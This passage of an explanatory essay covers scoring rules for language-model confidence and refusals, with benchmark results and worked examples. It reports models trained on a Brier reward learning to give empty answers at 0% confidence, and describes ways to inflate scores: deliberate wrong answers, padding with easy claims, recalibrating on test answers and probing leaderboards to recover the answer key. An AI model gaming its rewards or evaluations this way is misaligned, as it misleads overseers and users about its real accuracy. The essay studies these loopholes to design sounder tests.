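o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With a prompt to always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead in accuracy therefore came from guessing more often.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the prompt. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

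p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only above that threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9.

The rule is the cost-loss model in different units. Compared with checking, relying on a right answer saves C, and relying on a wrong one loses L − C. Dividing both by C gives scores of +1 and −(L − C)/C, which equals −t/(1 − t) when t = 1 − C/L. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version scaled by 1 − t, so a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t.

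Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four models with the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model writes two answers and declines to answer if it judges them inconsistent. With a penalty of 1, the average scores were:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
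| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The consistency check lowered accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Even with the rule stated, all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had refused every question. Telling them the penalty therefore did not eliminate their overconfidence.

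### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis runs a public leaderboard that penalizes errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The score is

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Refusals and partly correct answers score 0. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the scoring is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5, multiplied by 100. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that refusing is better than being wrong, but it doesn't give them the 50% threshold.

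In November 2025 the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), released in October, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have improved by more than the difference in scores.

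Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. An index of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Combined with its index of 54, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. From these figures, it is possible to estimate how the same answers would score with other penalties:

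| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 18 | −130 |

Claude leads when t is below about 0.35, and Gemini leads when t is higher. Claude could therefore be a reasonable choice for brainstorming and Gemini for looking up drug doses. The estimates assume that neither model would behave differently if told the penalty, which may be unfair to Claude.

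### Averaging the rule over thresholds

A tester who doesn't know the users' costs can average the rule over every threshold. Suppose a model states confidence c and the tester counts it as answering whenever t is below c. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) keeps the huge penalties near t = 1 from dominating the average. For a right answer, the average is

∫₀ᶜ 1 × 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

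and for a wrong answer it is

∫₀ᶜ −t/(1 − t) × 2(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

Both results equal y − (c − y)², where y is the outcome. The average over all questions is therefore accuracy minus the Brier score. This is 0.60 − 0.171 = 0.429 for model B and 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 for model A, which always stated 60%.

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected value is

p² − (c − p)²

which is highest when c = p, so the averaged rule is a proper score. An honest model can expect p², so the best policy is also to give the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone lacks this property, since a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. The averaged rule can also serve as a training reward.

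Choosing the weights means assuming how users' cost-loss ratios are distributed. According to Richardson, the Brier skill score equals the overall value of a forecast to a group of users with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1. The few real ratios he found were mostly near 0. If people who rely on chatbots have similar ratios, most of them need a high threshold, and an evenly weighted score gives too much weight to thresholds that few of them use.

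### Performance at every threshold

A Murphy curve shows the average loss at each threshold, so there is no need to choose weights. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains how to calculate it. A forecast incurs a loss only if it and the outcome fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the loss is twice the distance from the threshold to the outcome. For a language model with a confidence threshold of t, the loss is 2t for trusting a wrong answer and 2(1 − t) for rejecting a right one.

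| Threshold t | Loss for model A | Loss for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At trust thresholds below 50%, a user would trust every answer from either model, so the losses are equal. Model B does much better between 50% and 90%, because users can identify the 50 safer answers from its confidence. Between 90% and 95% it does slightly worse, because users trust answers marked 95% that are right only 90% of the time. Model B's better Brier score doesn't show that it performs worse in this range.

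Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that if one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper score and for every user in the cost-loss model. In their solar-flare example, the curve for the US forecasts is lower everywhere than the curve for the Korean ones. If the curves cross, different proper scores can rank the forecasters differently. For example, the logarithmic score gives each threshold t a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), so it depends more on thresholds near 0 and 1 than the Brier score does.

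Richardson's value curves are similar to Murphy curves but can show a higher value for the same forecasts, because he lets each user choose the cut-off that works best for them. *MW-Nowcast* does the same. These curves show what users could gain once they had learned to correct the probabilities, whereas a Murphy curve shows what they gain by taking the probabilities at face value, as most chatbot users would have to do.

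### Do models refuse more as penalties rise?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. The models could answer with a stated confidence or decline. On three sets of questions, refusal rates and stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, and the models answered almost everything even at the highest penalties. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

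After the models had responded, the researchers applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. These scores use the version of the rule that multiplies everything by 1 − t. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but do not use it.

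These gains are weak evidence that the models' stated confidence was useful, because all ten models still scored below zero. Refusing every question regardless of confidence would have scored higher, so much of the improvement may have come from refusing more often. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the threshold raised GPT-5-mini's average score across all penalties from 0.25 to 0.32. This gain was smaller, but it is better evidence that the stated confidence was useful.

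Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, found that their four models nearly always refused more as the threshold rose. One possible reason is that their prompt stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, leaving their models to work out that a penalty of 9 means answering only when more than 90% confident.

However, a model can refuse more often without following the confidence threshold in its prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75%, they refused 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold made the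 models refuse slightly less often.

Moon also looked for questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which makes no sense if its beliefs stay the same. Such inconsistent decisions affected up to 40% of the questions. Even when the prompt stated the chance that an answer was right, the models barely took the threshold into account, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy wasn't their only problem.

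Larger models may use their confidence more sensibly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer, and modeled refusals using confidence and question difficulty. In Moon's summary, the main finding is that confidence predicts refusals and, in one model, causes them. But the models didn't apply the stated threshold accurately. GPT-4o refused 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%.

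A tester can apply the threshold outside the model, so that raising the threshold never leads to more answers. The result still depends on how well the confidence is calibrated. When Moon calibrated confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, this method did worse at a threshold of 75% than the simple "I abstain" instruction.

### The share of answers that need no review

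A company that uses a language model may have a target accuracy instead of known costs. It can accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person to review. Alves and Vermeersch measured how many of Gemma 2 2B's answers a company could accept without review. The model got 81% of its answers right overall.

| Source of confidence | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|
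| Classifier on internal states | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Token probability | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Same model judging in a separate step | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Verbal confidence given with the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Verbal confidence had a lower ECE than the classifier, but it had too few distinct values and too little resolution to save any review. With the classifier and a 95% target, the company would accept wrong answers to about 3% of all questions. Reviewers would see a more useful selection, since 43% of the answers sent to them would be wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

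These shares fell sharply on unfamiliar material. On six other datasets, where the model got 65% of the answers right, the classifier could automate 20.7% of answers at the 95% target, and no other method exceeded 0.4%. These figures are a best case because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same answers they scored.

A 95% target for average accuracy is also less strict than a 95% threshold for each answer's chance of being right. Suppose 100 answers each have a 99% chance of being right. Adding 26 answers with only an 80% chance would still leave the average above 95%. If a mistake does a user 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user should reject those 26, even though accepting them would meet the target. Reporting the errors among the least certain accepted answers would reveal this problem.

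### When worse calibration is more useful

Quality and value can also conflict when people learn from a forecast. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate cancer. They practiced alone, then saw predictions from an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and then took a test without the classifier.

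One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw a recalibrated version, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions. The reliability term was 0.036 for the original probabilities and 0.005 for the recalibrated ones, so the recalibrated version was the better forecast. But only the people who saw the original probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Their average reliability term fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' terms hardly changed.

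This is probably because novices were too certain to begin with. A cautious classifier showed them confidence levels that suited their own ability, while the recalibrated one usually showed confidence close to 0% or 100%. Novices who used the cautious classifier didn't become noticeably better than the other groups at telling the cells apart, so they seem to have learned to be more cautious in general, not which images were difficult.

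This evidence concerns learning from an image classifier in a single session, and it doesn't show that chatbots should understate their confidence. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer still needs the accurate probability. The researchers warn against secretly altering it and suggest keeping it available alongside any version designed for teaching.

### Comparing ways to score refusals

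Suppose a cautious model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers the other 80, getting 60 right. A guessing model gives the same 80 answers but also guesses on the 20 that the cautious model refused, getting 5 of them right. An evasive model answers only its 10 easiest questions, all correctly.

| Measure | Cautious | Guessing | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with refusals counted as wrong | 60% | 65% | 10% |
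| Accuracy, with refusals dropped | 75% | 65% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate as defined by Artificial Analysis | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | 0 | −40 | 10 |

Counting refusals as wrong favors the guessing model, and excluding them favors the evasive one. The cautious model scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but the evasive model scores highest when it is 3. The second ranking is reasonable for users who need at least 75% confidence, because too many of the cautious model's extra answers are wrong. The hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero.

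When models also state their confidence, the tester has to decide how to count refusals in the Brier score. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues count refusals as random guesses with 25% confidence, which score 0.1875 on average. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, more than any other model. Dropping its refusals would improve its Brier score from 0.133 to roughly 0.12, about the same as that of GPT-5 High.

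Their rule prevents that, but it gives models a reason to refuse when they are moderately confident. A model that honestly reports a probability p of being right expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than the 0.1875 for a refusal whenever p is between 25% and 75%. At 50%, an honest answer scores 0.25, so the model would do better by refusing, even though its answer is twice as likely to be right as a random guess.

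The averaged rule removes this incentive by subtracting the Brier score from accuracy. A refusal treated as a random guess scores 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625 on average, while an honest answer scores p², which is higher whenever p is above 25%. For open-ended questions, where a random guess is almost never right, the tester can give a refusal 0 points, the same as an answer with 0% confidence.

Giving a refusal and a wrong answer marked "0%" the same score makes sense only for users who pay attention to the stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that some people ignore such warnings, and that withholding the answer may be better for them. A test for those users should penalize wrong answers whatever their stated confidence.

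Models can also refuse for reasons other than uncertainty. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals were on questions about words in well-known books, and most of these happened because the models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. Treating such refusals as guesses makes a model's score depend partly on its copyright policy. Testers should report refusals by cause where they can, along with the numbers of right and wrong answers, so that readers can apply a penalty that fits their use.

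## Ways to look better on a score without knowing more

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only when the event is fixed, the rule scores each forecast separately, and the forecaster cares only about its expected score. Researchers often describe the guarantee more broadly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that the Brier score directly aligns incentives with honest reporting. *REHEARSE* (2025), which has models play a scored quiz game to improve their calibration, describes its rule as one that "cannot be gamed". Both statements are true of the confidence a model attaches to an answer it has already given, but the guarantee doesn't cover which answer the model gives, how it compares with other models, or what a developer does to the confidences afterwards.

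Loopholes matter even if a model never learns how the tester scores it, because developers use scores to choose prompts, training methods and versions. In *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) also give a reason to use proper rules that doesn't depend on motives. Even if outcomes occur with the probabilities that one forecast states, an improper rule can give a different forecast a better expected score. It can therefore rank the worse of two models higher even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

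### Rules that reward maximum confidence

Some recent tests use improper rules. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and then asked how confident they were in each answer, from 1 to 100. A right answer with confidence x earned x points, and a wrong one lost x points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

px − (1 − p)x = x(2p − 1)

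When p is above one half, the expected score is highest at the maximum confidence. A model that believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right can expect 12 points for stating 60 and 20 points for stating 100. When p is below one half, the model does best by stating 1, the minimum confidence.

The published accuracies make it possible to calculate what each model would have scored by stating the same number every time:

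| Model | Right answers | Reported score | Always stating 100 | Always stating 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 13,795 | 13,800 | 138 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 8,543 | 6,600 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7,876 | 6,200 | 62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | −1,785 | −5,400 | −54 |

Any model that is right more than half the time can get a positive score by stating the same confidence for every answer. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a model is generally more confident when it is right, though Saadat and Nemzer interpret it that way. Gemini's winning score is 5 points below what it would have earned by always stating 100, so it is no evidence that Gemini's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude scored 1,943 and 1,676 points more than they would have by always stating 100, which was possible only because they were less confident, on average,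 in their wrong answers.

Weather forecasters have long known about this problem, and Jolliffe and Stephenson cite a 1967 note by Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein for the definition of hedging. The Brier score penalizes unjustified certainty, and Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat his system with only zeros and ones would be "fooling nobody but himself". The rule that Saadat and Nemzer used does not penalize unjustified certainty, and neither does scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome.

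An improper rule is sometimes easy to repair. Bröcker and Smith fix a linear score for quantities such as temperature by adding a term that depends only on the forecast, and the same approach works here. If c is the confidence as a fraction, the original rule gives c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. Adding c(1 − c) to every answer's score gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The repaired rule is the refusal rule averaged over thresholds, and its mean score is accuracy minus the Brier score.

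The scoring rule in *REHEARSE* is proper because it is logarithmic. On a question with four options, a right answer earns 55 points at 90% confidence and 60 at 99%, while a wrong answer loses 87 points at 90% and 187 at 99%. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% therefore gains about 5 points if the answer is right and loses another 100 if it is wrong, so it improves the expected score only if the answer has more than about a 95% chance of being right.

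ECE is not a proper score either, because a model can get a perfect result by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, as model A did.

### Skill scores that depend on the sample

Turning a proper score into a skill score also generally makes it improper, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005).

The Brier skill score has this problem in small tests if the reference is the test's own base rate, as in the earlier example of three events. The reference score is small in a lopsided sample, where nearly all the outcomes are the same, so the same error lowers the skill score more than it would in a balanced sample. A forecaster can therefore raise its expected score by shifting its forecasts toward the outcomes it would expect in a lopsided sample. Suppose a model assigns each of its answers an independent 70% chance of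 being right. Its expected skill score is highest if it states about 73% in a test of 20 questions, or about 70.4% in a test of 100.

In a separate 1973 paper, on hedging and skill scores, Murphy likewise found that a skill score for a whole collection of forecasts encourages only modest hedging and is approximately proper when the collection has about 100 forecasts or more. A skill score computed for each forecast separately may encourage much more hedging. Suppose a tester divides each answer's squared error by the squared error of a reference that always states 70%, averages the ratios, and subtracts the average from 1. The reference's squared error is 0.09 when an answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. A model that believes its answer has a 50% chance of being right can expect a skill of −0.64 if it states 50%, and 0.14 if it states 84%.

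The Brier skill score is proper again if the base rate comes from other data. Subtracting the model's score from the reference score also works, even if the base rate comes from the test itself, because the reference then only adds an amount that the model's stated confidence cannot change.

### Wrong answers on purpose

Neither remedy helps if a model can change the events. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and always states 90%. It has no skill, because it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Now suppose it deliberately answers half of the questions wrongly, with 0% confidence, and treats the rest as before:

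| Measure | Normal answers | Half wrong on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 45% |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Skill against own base rate | 0 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 0.81 | 0.405 |

The model now gives half as many right answers, yet its ECE is still perfect and its Brier score, AUROC and skill score have improved. It never misstates its confidence. Keeping the reference score fixed at 0.09 would only reduce the new skill score from 0.82 to 0.5.

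Changing to another strictly proper scoring rule can't make a model's expected reward the same for every event it might forecast. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a rule is strictly proper only if an honest forecaster's expected reward is a strictly convex function of its belief. The graph of such a function curves upward everywhere, so some beliefs always have a higher expected reward than others. The expected reward is highest under the Brier score for answers the model is certain are right or certain are wrong, and under accuracy minus the Brier score only for answers it is certain are right.

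*REHEARSE* closes the same loophole by setting a minimum confidence. On a four-option question, the model can't state less than 25%, and a wrong answer at 25% scores zero. Using fixed claims removes the loophole completely, because the model no longer chooses what it forecasts.

In an own-answer test, the tester can also ask the same questions without requesting confidence and compare the accuracy. A large drop in accuracy when the model has to state its confidence would be suspicious. A small drop could be harmless, since adding a confidence field made Gemma 2 2B slightly less accurate without any such strategy.

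Forecasts that influence their own outcomes create a related incentive. If a forecaster can raise an event's probability from 50% to 90% by predicting it, the expected Brier score for an honest forecast improves from 0.25 to 0.09. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can therefore reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecaster has limited influence on a yes-or-no event, some rules make the best report come as close as desired to what the forecaster believes after making it. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A factuality tester can avoid the problem by hiding the confidence from the grader, as suggested earlier.

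### Judging confidence only on the errors

People tend to examine forecasts after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public, and the scientists were acquitted only in 2015. If forecasters are judged only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

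They demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated observations. Each is the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster always states the overall average, and the extremist adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. Their mean squared errors were:

| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
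| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the high observations. The problem remains when forecasts are full probability distributions instead of single numbers. When Lerch and colleagues evaluated such forecasts with proper scores, the extremist still did best on the highest 5% of observations.

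For a language model, the equivalent mistake is to look only at confidence on wrong answers. A model can get a perfect result on that measure by stating 0% confidence every time. The original model B was perfectly calibrated, but its average confidence was 50% on wrong answers and 79% on right ones, so it would look overconfident if judged only on the wrong answers and underconfident if judged only on the right ones. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) uses the example of shops that run out of strawberries by midday to show that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation, even if the forecasts are calibrated.

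Counting errors more heavily has a milder version of the same effect. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If a tester multiplies the squared error by w for wrong answers and by 1 for right ones, the best confidence to state is

c = p / (p + w(1 − p))

With w = 3, a model that believes its answer has a 75% chance of being right should state 50%.

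Comparing confidence on right and wrong answers can still be informative. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* plots the two separately and finds no clear difference between the distributions, which suggests that the confidence contains little information about correctness. The plots also compare a model's confidence in the same answers when they are presented as its own and as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when they were attributed to the user but as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. Sorting by outcome can't explain that gap, because the answers were the same.

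A tester can study dangerous errors without creating this incentive by sorting answers by stated confidence and measuring what share of those given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Lerch and colleagues consider sorting by forecast unproblematic. For a single score, they recommend proper rules that emphasize a range of values instead of selecting cases by outcome, and these rules rank the perfect forecaster first again. For a language model, the tester can give more weight to high thresholds when averaging the refusal rule. But this emphasis may not make a test better at separating good forecasts from bad ones, since ordinary proper scores did this at least as well in most of Lerch and colleagues' simulations.

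### Contests with one winner

A leaderboard can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate even if its scoring rule is proper. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

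Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. Exaggerating worsens their expected score but makes the score more variable, which raises their chance of getting the unusually good score needed to win.

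With more questions, exaggeration can still help a model come first. Suppose the leader on a 20-question test has a Brier score of 0.095, and a challenger correctly estimates that each of its answers has an independent 80% chance of being right. If it states 80%, it has a 7% chance of getting the 19 or more right answers it needs to take the lead. If it states 90%, it needs only 18, and the chance rises to 21%, even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.17.

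Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he had modeled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. His victory doesn't prove that the strategy helped him win, but his account shows that a forecaster can put effort into winning the contest instead of predicting the events.

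Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest without randomness can't always make honesty strictly the best policy. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecast must sometimes do as well as the honest one. They solve this by drawing the winner by lottery. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the amount by which her squared error is lower than her rival's. In the example above, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly states 80% and 49.4% if she states 95%.

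The lottery for a single event often picks the worse forecaster. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. This version guarantees honesty only if the forecasters believe the result of one event provides no information about the others.

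A leaderboard for language models can report average scores with intervals for the differences, and treat models as tied when the test can't separate them, instead of naming a single winner. This gives developers less reason to exaggerate, though one might still gamble to get into the top group. Using more questions also helps, because luck has less effect on the average.

### Easy claims in long answers

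A model that writes long answers can improve its average score by adding claims nobody would doubt. Suppose it writes a biography of an obscure chemist with 10 claims, gives each 60% confidence, and gets 6 right. Its Brier score is 0.24 and its skill is 0. It then adds 30 obvious statements, such as "She worked with chemicals", all correct and all with 99% confidence. The Brier score falls to 0.06 and the skill rises to 0.33, although the reader has learned nothing more about the chemist.

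Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy penalizes deliberate mistakes, but it doesn't penalize adding obvious claims. Because those claims are true, adding them raises the score from 0.36 to 0.84. Giving each biography equal weight doesn't help either, because the obvious claims still dominate each biography's average.

Gneiting and Raftery explain that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, separating the forecaster's skill from the predictability of the events takes considerable care. Two biographies of the same person contain different claims, so their average scores aren't directly comparable.

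The safest remedy is to decide in advance which facts to test. A tester could prepare 20 questions about the chemist and score the probabilities that a reader gives after reading each model's biography, as Band and colleagues did with quiz questions. Padding the biography then has no direct benefit. If the tester has to score the model's own claims, they could group the claims by difficulty and use the average of the groups' reference scores, as Hamill and Juras suggest for different climates. In the example, the obvious claims have a reference score of 0 because they are all true, so the average reference score is 0.06 and the skill falls back to about 0.

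Grouping requires someone to judge which claims are easy, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. The tester should also remove repeated claims. Some easy claims are useful to a reader new to the subject, so the scoring should keep them from hiding poor performance on harder claims without penalizing a model for including them.

### Recalibrating on the test's own answers

Recalibration is a legitimate way to improve confidence scores if the developer fits the curve on answers other than the ones being scored, as Alves and Vermeersch did. Platt scaling reduced their classifier's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006.

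A developer who fits the curve on the test's own answers can improve a model's score even when its calibration needed no correction. On 200 questions, chance alone gave the perfectly calibrated model in the earlier calculation an average reliability term of 0.0084. Replacing each stated confidence with the frequency observed in the test reduces that term to 0 and improves the Brier score by the same amount. On new questions, the replacements would on average make the score worse. An improvement of 0.0084 could change a ranking, since the top three entries in ConfidenceBench are about 0.002 apart.

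If a leaderboard accepts repeated entries and publishes precise scores, a developer could find out which answers are right without the answer key. On a 200-question test, changing one answer's confidence from 50% to 100% lowers the Brier score by 0.00125 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.00375 if it is wrong. After checking each answer this way, the developer could submit the same answers with 100% confidence in the right ones and 0% in the wrong ones.

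ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep their questions private, which makes it harder to tune a model to them. A leaderboard should also limit the number of entries and require developers to fix any recalibration curve before the test. Publishing scores from before and after recalibration would then show how much of a good result comes from the model's own stated confidence and how much from the correction.

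## What happens when a model is trained on a proper score

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as to test it. Training places greater demands on the rule because it strengthens any behavior that scores well, including behavior nobody intended. In several recent experiments with proper scores, models learned to give wrong answers on purpose.

### Rewarding correctness alone

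Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error. For questions with checkable answers, the model usually writes several answers, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers like those that scored above the group's average more likely. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't encourage it to express uncertainty.

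In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on the AIME 2024 contest rose from about 88% to more than 98%, although the trained model solved only about 40% of the problems.

### The Brier reward and its repair

If the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better, a model does best by deliberately answering every question wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Each of those answers earns 0. An honest answer, with a chance p of being right and a reported confidence of p, earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 when p is 0.7.

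In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that they had already trained to answer questions correctly, with 63% accuracy, and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. The model then gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.

Their repair, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds 1 point for a right answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence,

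reward = y − (c − y)²

The bonus raises the expected reward for an honest answer to p − p(1 − p) = p². This is the same formula as the refusal rule averaged over all thresholds, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Failing on purpose still earns 0, but an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right now earns 0.01 on average.

The size of the bonus matters. If the Brier penalty has a weight of k, an honest answer earns

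p − kp(1 − p) = (1 − k)p + kp²

When p is small, p² is much smaller than p, so the sign of the expected score, kp² + (1 − k)p, depends on 1 − k. If the penalty's weight k is above 1, the model scores better by failing on the hardest questions. For example, doubling the penalty (k = 2) gives an expected score of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half.

The logarithmic score has the same fault at every weight. With 1 point for correctness, an honest answer earns

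p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For model A from the earlier examples, which was right 60% of the time and always stated 60%, the expected reward under the log score is 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. It would do better by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence, which scores 0. Giving the log score a smaller weight lowers the probability of being right at which an honest attempt beats deliberate failure, but never to zero. The log penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0%, so no fixed bonus can always cover it. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough.

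| Chance of being right | Brier alone | RLCR | Brier penalty doubled | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

These are the expected rewards for honest answers. Failing on purpose gives a reward of 0 in every column, so with the log score, answering honestly has a higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being correct is above about 65%.

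RLCR still favors vague answers if the grader accepts them. For their main training set, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer.

### RLCR on HotpotQA

That training set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Each question comes with both paragraphs and several irrelevant ones. To create more uncertainty, Damani and colleagues removed one key paragraph from a third of the 20,000 training questions and both from another third. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer, write an analysis of what might be wrong, and then state its confidence. They tested it on 1,000 other questions with both key paragraphs present.

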